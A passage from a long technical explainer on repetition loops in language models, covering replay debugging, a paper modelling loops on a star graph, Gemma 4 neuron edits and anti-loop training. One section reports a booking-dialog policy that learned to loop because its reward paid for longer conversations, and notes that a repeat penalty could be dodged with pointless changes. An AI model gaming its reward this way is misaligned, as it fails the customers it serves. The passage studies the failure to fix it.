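| It hands over the booking again, by a clear margin | The model or its input |
| It checks availability, by a clear margin | A serving fault |
| The two actions have nearly equal scores | Ordinary numerical variation |

At higher temperatures, the original action may have been an unlucky draw, so the operator should look at its probability in the replay. Chance is enough to explain a handover with a probability of 20%, but not a Thai greeting with a probability of one in a billion.

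If the replay points to a serving fault, the next step is to send the request to the server that originally handled it. Sending it through the normal route takes many more attempts. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server at random, an operator needs about 373 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching one. Even at 16%, they need about 18.

A replay can also miss a real fault. Anthropic's top-k bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were enabled. The company never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. A log of the highest-scoring tokens, saved when the model produced the reply, would help in such cases. If the system used greedy decoding and the chosen token wasn't at the top of that list, the selection step was at fault.

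The operator also has to check that the input is right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete it again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug lasted from March 26 to April 10. Anthropic could immediately rule out a serving fault, but its evaluations didn't reproduce the problem at first, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find.

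Replaying one of those requests could have reproduced the repetition and made the model look responsible, because the reasoning was already missing from the input. To find the bug, someone would have had to compare the logged input with what Claude Code was supposed to send. The Codex team made a similar comparison in its own investigation, checking the raw tokens that several months of its software versions sent to the model. It found two extra newlines around the description of the tools and concluded after further tests that they did not affect performance.

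## Path-finding on a star graph: why trained models repeat themselves

If the input is correct and the model repeats itself again when an operator replays the loop on a healthy server, the cause is probably in what the model learned. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, which Charilaos Pipis, Shivam Garg and colleagues first published in December 2025, examines how training can produce such loops. They measured loops in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and then reproduced the problem in a small transformer that searches for a path through a graph.

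### Loops in open reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or symbols) at least 20 times.

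The threshold is strict to avoid false alarms. Counting any 10-gram that appeared ten times raised the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%. A reading of responses that only this looser count had flagged showed that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. However, the strict count misses a model that repeats an argument in new words.

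| Model | Whose output it learned from | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

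The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. Within the Qwen and OpenThinker groups, larger models looped less. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models, though not every later study did.

The OpenThinker models learned to predict text written by QwQ-32B, their teacher. A student that had learned perfectly would loop about as often as its teacher. The smallest student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%, so the student must have learned something incorrectly. Pipis and colleagues call such mismatches errors in learning and consider them a key cause of loops.

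Hard problems also produced more loops, except in the two Phi-4 models. The researchers ranked problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature 0, the smallest OpenThinker model looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often got stuck after finding and presenting the answer, repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached that point more often when the problem was easy.

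In one transcript, the smallest OpenThinker model gets stuck on a hard problem. The task is to pair twelve letters at random, write each pair in alphabetical order as a word, and find the probability that the last of the six words contains G. The model correctly counts the pairings, but then repeatedly explains that each word is a sorted pair and never reaches the useful observation that no pair can consist of two letters after G.

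The researchers cut this transcript where the final loop begins and had each model continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did, though one of the teacher's two distinct solutions missed a case. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check for a useful insight, which it found in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

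### A hard step beside an easy one

The paper's main explanation is that a model can give the highest probability to an easy, useless action because it has to divide the rest among several hard ones. Suppose customers reach the same point in a booking with five equally common kinds of request, each needing a different next action, and the restaurant's assistant can't tell the five kinds apart. In the transcripts it was trained on, staff take the right action 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time they read the booking back to the customer, which is possible whatever the request.

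Proposition 3.1 in the paper covers this situation for n kinds of context and n matching hard actions. The training data contain the right hard action with probability 1 − p and the easy action with probability p. A learner that can't tell the contexts apart has to use one set of probabilities in all of them. Its average loss is

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σ log qᵢ

where q₀ is the probability it gives the easy action and qᵢ the probability it gives hard action i. The loss is lowest when each probability equals that action's overall share of the training data:

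q₀ = p  and  qᵢ = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the assistant gives reading the booking back a probability of 0.30 and each of the five useful actions 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, for a loss of 1.74. Giving the useful actions 0.18 each and reading the booking back 0.10 would raise the loss to 1.89, so training reverses that change. An assistant that could tell the requests apart would reach a loss of 0.61.

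Greedy decoding always reads the booking back, the action with probability 0.30, although staff took the right action more than twice as often. With p = 0.3, this happens as soon as the learner confuses three or more hard actions. If reading the booking back doesn't help the assistant tell the requests apart, it faces the same choice and reads the booking back again.

Sampling changes how often the easy action wins. Dividing the scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

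| Temperature | Easy action | Each hard action | Average number of choices until the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 3.8% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10.4% | 9.6 |
| 1 | 30% | 14.0% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 23% | 15.5% | 6.5 |

The last column assumes that every action except the right one leads back to the same decision. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 removes most of the repeats. But a policy that had learned the transcripts properly would take the right action 70% of the time at temperature 1 and need 1.4 choices on average. The confused policy can't get near that 70% at any temperature, because even completely random choice among the six actions gives the right one only 16.7% of the time.

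### The walk to the goal

To test this explanation, Pipis and colleagues needed a task in which they knew which action was right, which action was hard to learn and which action just went back, so they adapted one from Bachmann and Nagarajan. The graph has a start node with a single edge to a root, and five branches, each four edges long, lead out from the root. The goal is the node at the end of one branch. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of all the edges, and has to write out the nodes of a walk from start to goal. The node labels change randomly between examples so that the model can't memorise routes.

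The training walks imitate a chain of thought that sometimes starts over. At every node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The researchers trained a transformer with 12 layers and about 85 million weights on two million examples.

Most steps are easy. A node on a branch has one outgoing edge, so the model only has to find that node in the list and copy the node after it. To jump back, the model copies the start node. But at the root, it has to choose among five edges, and the correct one depends on which branch ends at the goal, four steps away. Transformers trained this way learn the easy steps early and then, at the root, tend to spread their probability evenly over the five branches.

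The proposition predicts that, under greedy decoding, the model moves from the start to the root, because that move has a probability of about 0.7. It then returns to the start, because at the root jumping back has a probability of about 0.30 and each branch only about 0.14. A perfect learner would never jump back, because at every node it would give the correct next step a probability of 0.7 and jumping back 0.3.

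The trained transformer looped between start and root more at low temperatures than at higher ones. It could still leave the loop because it receives the whole walk so far, so its probabilities can shift as the walk gets longer. At temperature 0.2, it returned from root to start 6.2 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 19.8% of walks, about the same as if it had chosen a branch at random.

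Higher temperatures did not improve that accuracy, because the training walks never entered a wrong branch and so never showed how to recover from one. In a second version, the walks took a wrong branch from the root with probability 0.2 and returned to the root when the branch ended. A model trained on these walks could try several branches. Its accuracy was close to zero under greedy decoding and rose with temperature, as accuracy does for many real reasoning models.

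Shortening each branch from four edges to two removed the loops. The 12-layer model then learned the choice at the root and reached the goal almost every time at every temperature. There were still five branches, so the number of options was not the problem. What mattered was whether the model could tell which one was right. Smaller models failed on the same short branches:

| Model | Returns to start per walk, temperature 0 | Accuracy, temperature 0 to 1 | Average probability of jumping back from the root |
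|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 85 million weights | 0 | Near perfect | 0.286 |
| 2 layers, 14.2 million | 10.4 | 28–35% | 0.472 |
| 1 layer, 7.1 million | 53.0 | 6–15% | 0.745 |

The last column shows that the proposition is only part of the explanation. It predicts that the easy action keeps its share of 0.3, but the small models gave it more. Walks with many returns count more heavily in these averages, but the figures for the two smaller models were still 0.356 and 0.532 when each walk counted equally. The researchers suspect that models overestimate the jump because it is common in the training data and easy to learn. They found the same overestimate early in the training of larger models, but they leave a full explanation to later work.

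### Repeating the same mistake

A model can also loop when it has learned almost the right probabilities. In another experiment, each training walk took one of the five branches at random whenever it reached the root, followed it to the end, and went back to the start if the branch was wrong. The right probability for each branch is therefore 0.2, which is easy to learn.

The trained model came close to a perfect learner, which has no preference among the branches. It gave the branch it visited most often a probability of about 0.21. But its error favoured the same branch on later visits, so greedy decoding kept sending the walk down a branch it had already tried. The loop comes more from the persistence of this error than from its size, because independent errors that changed the ranking on every visit would soon send the walk down a different branch.

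Sampling works much better here. Suppose one branch has 0.21 and the others share the rest equally. At temperature 0.2, the preferred branch gets about 25%. In the earlier example, where the easy action has 0.30 and each hard one 0.14, the easy action gets 90% at the same temperature. At temperature 1, the walks of the model with small errors averaged 29.6 nodes, compared with 29.9 for the process that generated the training data. (The first version of the paper had reported 44.7 and 27.7, before a correction.)

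Pipis and colleagues also tried to remove the repetition by changing the training walks. After the first choice at the root, they lowered the probability of each branch already visited by a fixed margin and divided the difference equally among the unvisited ones. With a margin of 0.1, the first branch drops from 0.2 to 0.1 on the next visit to the root, and the other four rise to 0.225. A model trained on these walks reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never tried a branch twice.

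The two causes can act together. In a graph with ten branches, the training walks chose the right one half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. Suppose the model tries a wrong branch and comes back. It can identify that branch from the record, so it assigns it a probability of 0.125, matching how often the training walks took such a branch. It can't tell the other nine apart, so it divides the remaining 0.875 equally among them, giving each about 0.097. The branch that just failed is therefore the most likely single choice. Under greedy decoding, the model visited its most frequent branch 16.9 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 15% of walks. At temperature 1, it reached the goal in 79.8% of walks.

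Something similar happened in a real transcript. The smallest OpenThinker model, the student, had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, then started again and made the same mistake five more times. When the teacher continued from the first contradiction, it found the error in all five greedy continuations. With sampling at temperature 0.7, the student escaped the contradiction in 19 of 50 continuations and the teacher in all 50.

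### How repeated text strengthens a loop

In both transcripts, the model's probability for its most likely next token rose towards 1 as the final loop continued. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this comes from the few texts in the training data that repeat themselves many times. They tested the idea on the graph with four-edge branches by making one in 1,000 training examples a walk that went back and forth between start and root.

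So few examples could matter because each return from the root to the start makes it more likely, from the record alone, that the walk is one of the looping examples. Going from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk, but is certain in a looping example. A model that tracked these probabilities exactly would jump back from the root with a probability of 30% on its first visit, 39% after three returns, 84% after five and 96% after six.

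The trained model behaved similarly, and its probability of jumping back rose towards 1 in most walks. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6.2 to 33.5, and accuracy fell from 19.8% to 10.0%. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, because the model treats its own earlier jumps as evidence about the kind of walk it is in.

A better model can also loop when it continues from the student's transcript. Later in the divisibility problem, the student had found all three combinations it was looking for but kept rechecking them. When the researchers gave the teacher the transcript up to that point, all five of its greedy continuations also looped. The teacher did not loop when it continued from the earlier point in the same transcript, so the repetitive text in between may have contributed. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) links the persistence of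 loops to a particular attention pattern.

### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

Raising the temperature does not change the model's weights, so it does not make the model better at predicting which action is right. In the letter-pairing problem, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the student's useful continuations from 1 to 8 out of 50, while the teacher had 32. At high temperatures the OpenThinker students rarely looped, but they still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard a higher temperature as a reasonable fix for small errors and a stopgap for large ones.

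It also works less well once a loop has started, because a token with a probability near 1 leaves little probability for the alternatives. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 post from Liquid AI, a company that develops small models, reports significant looping even at temperature 0.67. A model can also loop without repeating its exact words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* found that a substantial share of failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems resumed from a step the model had already rejected, with both greedy decoding and sampling.

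Sampling at a high temperature can also lower a model's scores. After Liquid AI trained two small models to stop looping, both scored best at low temperatures and worse near temperature 1. Before that training, one of them had scored better as the temperature rose and the loops became rarer. The company suggests that people may have thought high temperatures helped models explore, when the main benefit was fewer loops, but its evidence comes from only these two models.

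### When the reward pays for repetition

The star-graph model loops because it couldn't learn a useful step. A policy can also learn to loop because its training rewards looping. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) showed this for a booking assistant. The assistant's policy was a small network without attention, trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions on a simulated customer and was adjusted to collect more reward.

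They define a loop dialogue as one in which, for some turn t and some n greater than 0,

(sₜ, aₜ) = (sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ)

Here a is the system's action. The state s contains the customer's latest action, the system's previous one, what the customer has asked for so far, and the number of matching entries in the database. In the paper's example, the customer says she is looking for details on a restaurant, the system asks whether she would like to try it, and they keep repeating these two sentences. The state doesn't change, so the policy receives the same input each turn.

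The reward came from a second network, the reward estimator, which learned from human conversations in MultiWOZ. In the original 2019 method, Guided Dialog Policy Learning, the estimator learns to give high values to state-action pairs from human conversations and low values to pairs from the policy's own conversations. The policy and estimator train alternately, an arrangement called adversarial learning.

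Shimoyama and colleagues worked out that without the second half of that objective, nothing trains the estimator to give any human-like action a low value, so it tends to give them all high values. The policy's reward is the total of these values over a conversation, so longer conversations earn more. If every human-like action earns 1 point and each turn counts 1% less than the one before, a booking completed in five turns earns 4.9 points, while a loop that runs to the 40-turn limit earns 33.1.

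The adversarial half makes the same loop costly. The estimator's objective is

max Σ f(s, a) × (p_human(s, a) − p_policy(s, a))

where f is the value it gives a pair and the two probabilities are how often the pair occurs in human and in policy conversations. If "Would you like to try it?" makes up 1% of human turns in some state and a looping policy raises that to 30%, the bracket is −0.29, and the estimator gains by making f very low. The policy then loses reward each time it repeats the question.

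In tests with a rule-based customer simulator, loops became more common during training without the adversarial half and less common with it. But after about ten of the 50 rounds of training, the system trained with the full method increasingly told customers that nothing was available, which made the simulator hang up at once. The drop in performance disappeared when the researchers removed conversations containing this action from the human data.

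Shimoyama and colleagues therefore dropped adversarial learning and gave every repeated state-action pair a reward of −30,000. The resulting policy also looped less, did not start turning customers away, and completed more bookings than the original method. The penalty has no exception for useful repeats, such as reading out a reference number again for a customer who keeps mishearing it. It also applies only to exact repeats, so a policy could avoid it by making pointless changes to the booking.

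### From one node to a sentence

In the star graph, an action is one token, the right action is known, and the list of edges contains everything the model needs. In a real reasoning model, an action is more like a short passage that carries out one step. The proposition also applies to passages, but the same step can be worded in too many ways for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities. Pipis and colleagues could show that the teacher made progress more often than the student, but not how the student divided its probability among the alternatives.

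The graph also stays the same throughout a walk, whereas a real assistant can receive a new message or tool result that breaks a loop or starts one. Other causes may also contribute, including early mistakes that make later ones more likely. The researchers also argue that reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of loop, because it resembles training a model on the best of its own attempts, and those attempts may still contain steps it can't learn reliably. The two Phi-4 models offer a little evidence, since light reinforcement learning left the looping rate about the same, but neither model was trained specifically to stop looping.

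### Training models out of loops

Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints at the places in a teacher's text that are hard for a student to predict. This would address the cause directly, but they did not test it on language models. Developers have tested several methods that target repetition.

Liquid AI trained models to avoid loops by targeting only the token where each loop begins. Its program collected responses in which a passage of at least 60 characters appeared at least four times, and found the first token of the first repeat. Training then lowered that token's probability and raised those of up to 20 alternatives that were already plausible under the model, while keeping the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. In one model, "the" began 11.4% of the loops and "Wait" only 2.6%, despite its reputation for starting them.

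By the company's own figures, an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model looped on 10.2% of hard maths and programming prompts before the training and 1.4% after it. For Qwen3.5-4B, from another developer, the rate fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Test scores also rose, although the training taught no maths or programming, which suggests that the loops had been stopping the models from giving answers they could already reach. This is consistent with the letter-pairing problem, where the student sometimes found a useful step when sampling. It doesn't show that the method helps when a model has no useful alternative. Training for too long damaged the models and often created new loops. A second round was sometimes needed because other tokens had begun to start loops.

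A smaller model from the same company was penalised for repetition in two later stages of training. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes a preference stage, where the model learned to favour one response over another and a looping response always counted as the worse one. A reinforcement learning stage then added a penalty for repeated sequences of words. The share of looping responses fell from 14.98% before these stages to 4.32% after the first and 0.36% after the second. Both stages also trained other behaviour, so the penalties may not account for the whole drop.

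An explicit penalty may not always be necessary. In *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), the reward came from a model trained on human preferences, which gave repetitive answers low scores without a specific rule against them. On a programming test, the share of responses cut off for length fell from 5.27% to 0.38%. This measures repetition only indirectly, since a response can be too long without looping. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) counts endless but non-repeating responses separately.

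Developers can also remove loops from the training data, and the experiment with one looping walk in 1,000 is a reason to do so. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, describes a check for stuck tool calls in its recordings of an agent searching Wikipedia.

Operators who can't retrain a model can discourage repeats while it generates text. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tested one such method, DRY, on three small models, where it cut exact loops by 47% compared with no control. Forbidding every repeated sequence cut them slightly more but also blocked necessary repetition. A booking assistant, for example, may well have to write the same date, name or tool call twice. These controls, like a higher temperature, don't change the model's weights, so a model that can't identify the useful step still has to guess.

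## Repetition in Gemma 4: searching for the responsible neurons

Training a model to stop looping changes many weights at once and doesn't show which of them produced the loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Aristotelis Lazaridis and colleagues at the company EdgeRunner AI looked for a small number of components behind the loops in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, and edited them without retraining the model. The edits reduced looping, but repeating the search on other loops mostly turned up different neurons.

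### Lists that collapse

The eight test prompts ask for lists, such as the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon or every episode of the TV series *The Wire*. Each model answered each prompt with eight random seeds, with and without "thinking", a mode in which it writes out intermediate steps first. This gave 128 responses per model, at temperature 0.7 and with a limit of 1,536 tokens. The smallest model, E2B, had the worst result, looping in seven of its eight responses to the constellation prompt with thinking off.

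Lazaridis and colleagues describe two kinds of loop. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase, such as "S1E6: The Detail ... no," word for word until it reaches the limit. In a soft loop, the model continues a list, but the entries become identical. In one list of constellations, E2B was mostly correct up to number 47, then gave Volans for every entry from 48 to 88.

A program detects a tight loop if the response ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. It detects a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines are identical, ignoring numbering, capitalization and spacing. To check the program, people labelled 81 responses without seeing its results and found repetition in 44. The program had flagged 41 of the 81, 36 of them correctly, for a precision of 36/41 = 0.878 and a recall of 36/44 = 0.818. The team chose the 81 responses partly based on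 the program's results, so these figures may not hold for typical responses.

The loops the program missed had repeated blocks longer than 40 tokens or blocks that changed slightly each time. It also raised some false alarms. In longer tests, the largest model, 31B, checked its list of constellations by noting none under W, X, Y or Z, and the program counted these lines as a soft loop.

### From a layer to a neuron

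The search started from one recorded loop per model. The small network in each transformer layer is made up of neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the hidden state.

The researchers first removed each layer's attention or small network, one at a time, by setting its output to zero, and measured how this changed the probability of the loop's next token. In E2B's constellation loop, that token was "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", and its probability was 0.99997 before any removal. Only three layers mattered. Removing the small network in layer 13 lowered the probability to 0.017, removing the attention in layer 14 lowered it to almost zero, and removing the small network in layer 15 lowered it to 0.002.

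They then scored every neuron in a candidate layer by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

Δₙ = −Σₚ aₙ(p) × ∂log P(t) / ∂aₙ(p)

Here aₙ(p) is the activation of neuron n at position p, and P(t) is the probability of the loop's next token. The gradient is how fast the log-probability changes as the activation changes. The score estimates how much the log-probability would change if the neuron's activation were set to zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at one position, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the log-probability. Its score is −0.6, so removing it should multiply the token's probability by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. A negative score means the neuron makes the loop's next token more likely, and a positive score means it makes the token less likely. The method scores all the neurons at once, but it assumes that the log-probability changes linearly with each neuron's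 activation.

The team then edited the weights of the highest-ranked neurons by zeroing, enlarging, shrinking or reversing the vector that each one writes. Finally, they generated full answers with the edited model, counted the loops and checked the model's scores on general tests. They used these full answers to choose which edit to keep.

The 26B model needed a different method because it is a mixture of experts. Each of its 30 layers has 128 small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers looked for experts that the router picked far more often inside a loop than before it. They switched off three experts, each of which the router had picked for under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% inside it.

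### What the edits changed

After settling on the edits, the team tested them with new seeds on six prompts that had played no part in choosing them.

| Model | Edit | Loops on the original prompts, out of 128 | Loops on the held-out prompts, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
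| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

On the held-out prompts, 46 of 384 responses looped before the edits and 12 of 384 after. The evidence is strongest for E4B and 31B, while chance could explain the change in 26B. All the loops occurred on four prompts that reworded the original ones. The two new requests, for the US states and the chemical elements, caused no loops before or after the edits. The test therefore shows that the edits can reduce looping with new wording and new seeds, but it provides little evidence about other tasks.

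Fewer loops didn't always mean better answers. After its edit, E2B gave 69.5% of the items on the held-out lists, down from 79.5%, and hit the token limit more often. The team also tried reversing just one neuron in E2B, which removed all 13 loops on the original prompts. On the held-out prompts, it fixed five loops but caused three new ones.

### Random edits as a control

An edit might reduce loops simply because it disturbs the model. To check this, Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits to each model, each changing the same number of components as the chosen edit, in the same layers and in the same way. The table shows the share of held-out responses that looped, based on 48 responses for each unedited model and each edit.

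| Model | Thinking | Unedited | Chosen edit | Random edits, average and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | On | 0% | 2% | 1% (0–4%) |
| E2B | Off | 13% | 0% | 8% (6–10%) |
| E4B | On | 19% | 4% | 13% (8–17%) |
| E4B | Off | 19% | 0% | 17% (15–21%) |
| 31B | On | 27% | 6% | 18% (10–23%) |
| 31B | Off | 0% | 0% | 0.4% (0–2%) |
| 26B | On | 10% | 4% | 5% (2–8%) |
| 26B | Off | 8% | 8% | 7% (4–10%) |

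The chosen edit beat all five random ones for E4B in both modes, for E2B with thinking off and for 31B with thinking on. For 26B in both modes and E2B with thinking on, its result fell within the range of the random edits, so there is no evidence that the search found the right components. With thinking off, 31B had no loops to remove.

Five random edits are too few for a strong comparison, because the chosen edit would come out best of the six about one time in six even if it were no better than a random one. The random edits also reduced looping. In 31B with thinking on, they lowered the rate from 27% to about 18% on average, nearly half the chosen edit's reduction. Some of this drop could be chance, but comparing the chosen edit only with the unedited model may exaggerate how much the choice of neurons mattered.

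### Rankings that change from loop to loop

If the search identifies the neurons responsible for looping, it should find roughly the same ones in every loop. The team tested this with six recorded loops from E4B and six from 31B. For each loop, they ranked all the neurons in the edited layer. They then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

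| Comparison | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, same prompt | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| Rank correlation, different prompts | 0.007 | 0.138 |
| Overlap of the top 100, same prompt | 0.097 | 0.205 |
| Overlap of the top 100, different prompts | 0.081 | 0.198 |

Two loops on the same prompt gave almost unrelated neuron rankings, so the top 100 neurons used to explain one loop would be mostly different for the next. In 31B, the rankings agreed about as little as those from loops on different prompts. The score still contains some information, because two random lists of 100 from the 10,240 neurons in E4B's layer would overlap by only about 0.01.

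The layer test was also unstable. The layer that the team later edited had the strongest effect in the original recordings of E4B and 31B, but not in any of the 12 loops in the stability test. The researchers had to drop two other 31B loops because the model didn't loop when they ran it again in different software.

Even on the original loop, the edit that worked in E2B was in layers 10 and 12, although layers 13 to 15 contributed most to the word "Scor". Zeroing neurons in a later layer, such as 15, was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on another constellation. Yet zeroing the key neuron in layer 10 at the loop position changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. The researchers think its small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens. The layer test measures which layers produce the next token once the model is already looping, and a neuron that helps start the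 loop may have little effect by then.

These results show that a single ranking is not a reliable list of the neurons that cause loops. They don't affect the evidence for the edits, which comes from full answers on held-out prompts. Loops could still have a stable cause, since the rankings might differ only because the score is a rough estimate or because several groups of neurons can have the same effect. The loops could also have different causes.

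A better estimate would probably not be enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small for a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name. They used activation patching, giving each connection in turn the signal it would have in an altered sentence. A connection's importance varied widely from one sentence to the next, even without approximation, and faster gradient-based methods added further noise.

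*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that different components can do the same job. It studied circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour. The behaviour was copying, where a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should predict D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one group of words generally worked for the others too. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect differences, as they did in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

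*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for one task in GPT-2 small. It varied reasonable research choices, such as the test data and the measure of success. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, but their functions were almost uncorrelated. Different lists of components may therefore describe the same mechanism in some cases and different mechanisms in others. Researchers could test which is true in Gemma 4 by editing the neurons ranked highest for one loop and measuring how well this stops another loop.

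The 31B experiments come close to such a test and suggest that the causes partly differ. With thinking on, the unedited model looped in 13 of 64 responses. Zeroing only the neurons that ranked high for both *Firefly*, another TV series, and *The Wire* left 9 to 11 loops. Zeroing both the top 1,000 for *Firefly* and the top 100 for *The Wire* left none. Loops about *Firefly* often repeated the episode title "The Message", while loops about *The Wire* often repeated "The Detail", so some neurons may support a particular answer rather than repetition in general. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found that rephrased prompts tend to activate different circuits. Its improved search method reduced the variation between samples of similar prompts, but the differences between phrasings come from the model itself.

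### The same repetition from different components

Even loops with identical text can involve different components. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) used pairs of prompts that led Pythia, a family of open research models, to repeat exactly the same words. One prompt in each pair was ordinary text, and the model began to repeat itself unaided. The other already contained the repeated passage twice, so the model only had to continue the pattern.

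In the model with 1.4 billion weights, repetition after ordinary text was confident from the start, and many attention heads contributed to it. In the copying prompts, the model's confidence started much lower and rose sharply around the second repetition. One head pushed towards the repeated token after ordinary text but against it in the copying prompts, and another was active only in the copying prompts. Two heads contributed in both cases, but after ordinary text they became most active only once the passage had appeared twice. This suggests that copying can take over a loop that began in another way. The two cases differed less in the smallest model.

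Researchers often attribute this copying to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a conversation contains "Friday at seven" and later "Friday at", an induction head makes "seven" more likely to come next. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on "repetition neurons", in which those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeated pattern and those in the top layers tend to reproduce it. It also describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads influence the output so strongly that other heads have little effect.

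The model also needs these heads to follow examples in a prompt, so switching them off isn't a simple remedy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested how removing repetition neurons, induction heads or both affects repetition and learning from examples. According to Lazaridis and colleagues, the study chose carefully which layers to change, and so reduced repetition while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples.

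### Neurons that take part in several features

Part of the difficulty may be that a neuron is the wrong unit to rank. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across several neurons, so one neuron can take part in many features.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, with these invented directions:

| Feature | Direction | Reading with both neurons | Reading without the first neuron |
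|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last entry | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Name an episode | (−0.5, 0.87) | About 1 | 0.76 |
| Number a line | (−0.5, −0.87) | About 1 | 0.76 |

A feature's reading is the dot product of the neurons' activations with that feature's direction, when only that feature is active. Removing the first neuron completely stops the repetition, but also weakens the other two features by about a quarter. The neuron is useful to edit, but calling it "the repetition neuron" would be wrong. Its score would also depend on which features were active in the recorded loop, which could help explain why rankings change between loops.

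A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's hidden state x from a small number of directions chosen from a long list:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂, with a penalty that keeps most fᵢ at zero. Researchers can turn a feature up or down by adding or subtracting its direction, which usually changes many neurons at once.

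Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used this method on three models. They amplified one feature at a time and labelled it a repetition feature if this brought the model's answers to at least 0.4 on a score for repeated words. On questions that asked for lists, amplifying all the repetition features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the score from 0.25 to 0.66, while amplifying the same number of ordinary features raised it only to 0.27.

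The rise was partly so large because the researchers had chosen the features for their ability to cause repetition. Turning the features off is a better test, and it lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.18. On ordinary questions, which already produced little repetition, the score barely changed. The features found in more than one set of questions were associated with names, times and mathematics. This fits the Gemma result that what keeps a loop going depends partly on its subject. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked only neurons and experts, so it is still unknown whether features would rank more consistently across Gemma's loops.

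### Long runs of a single word

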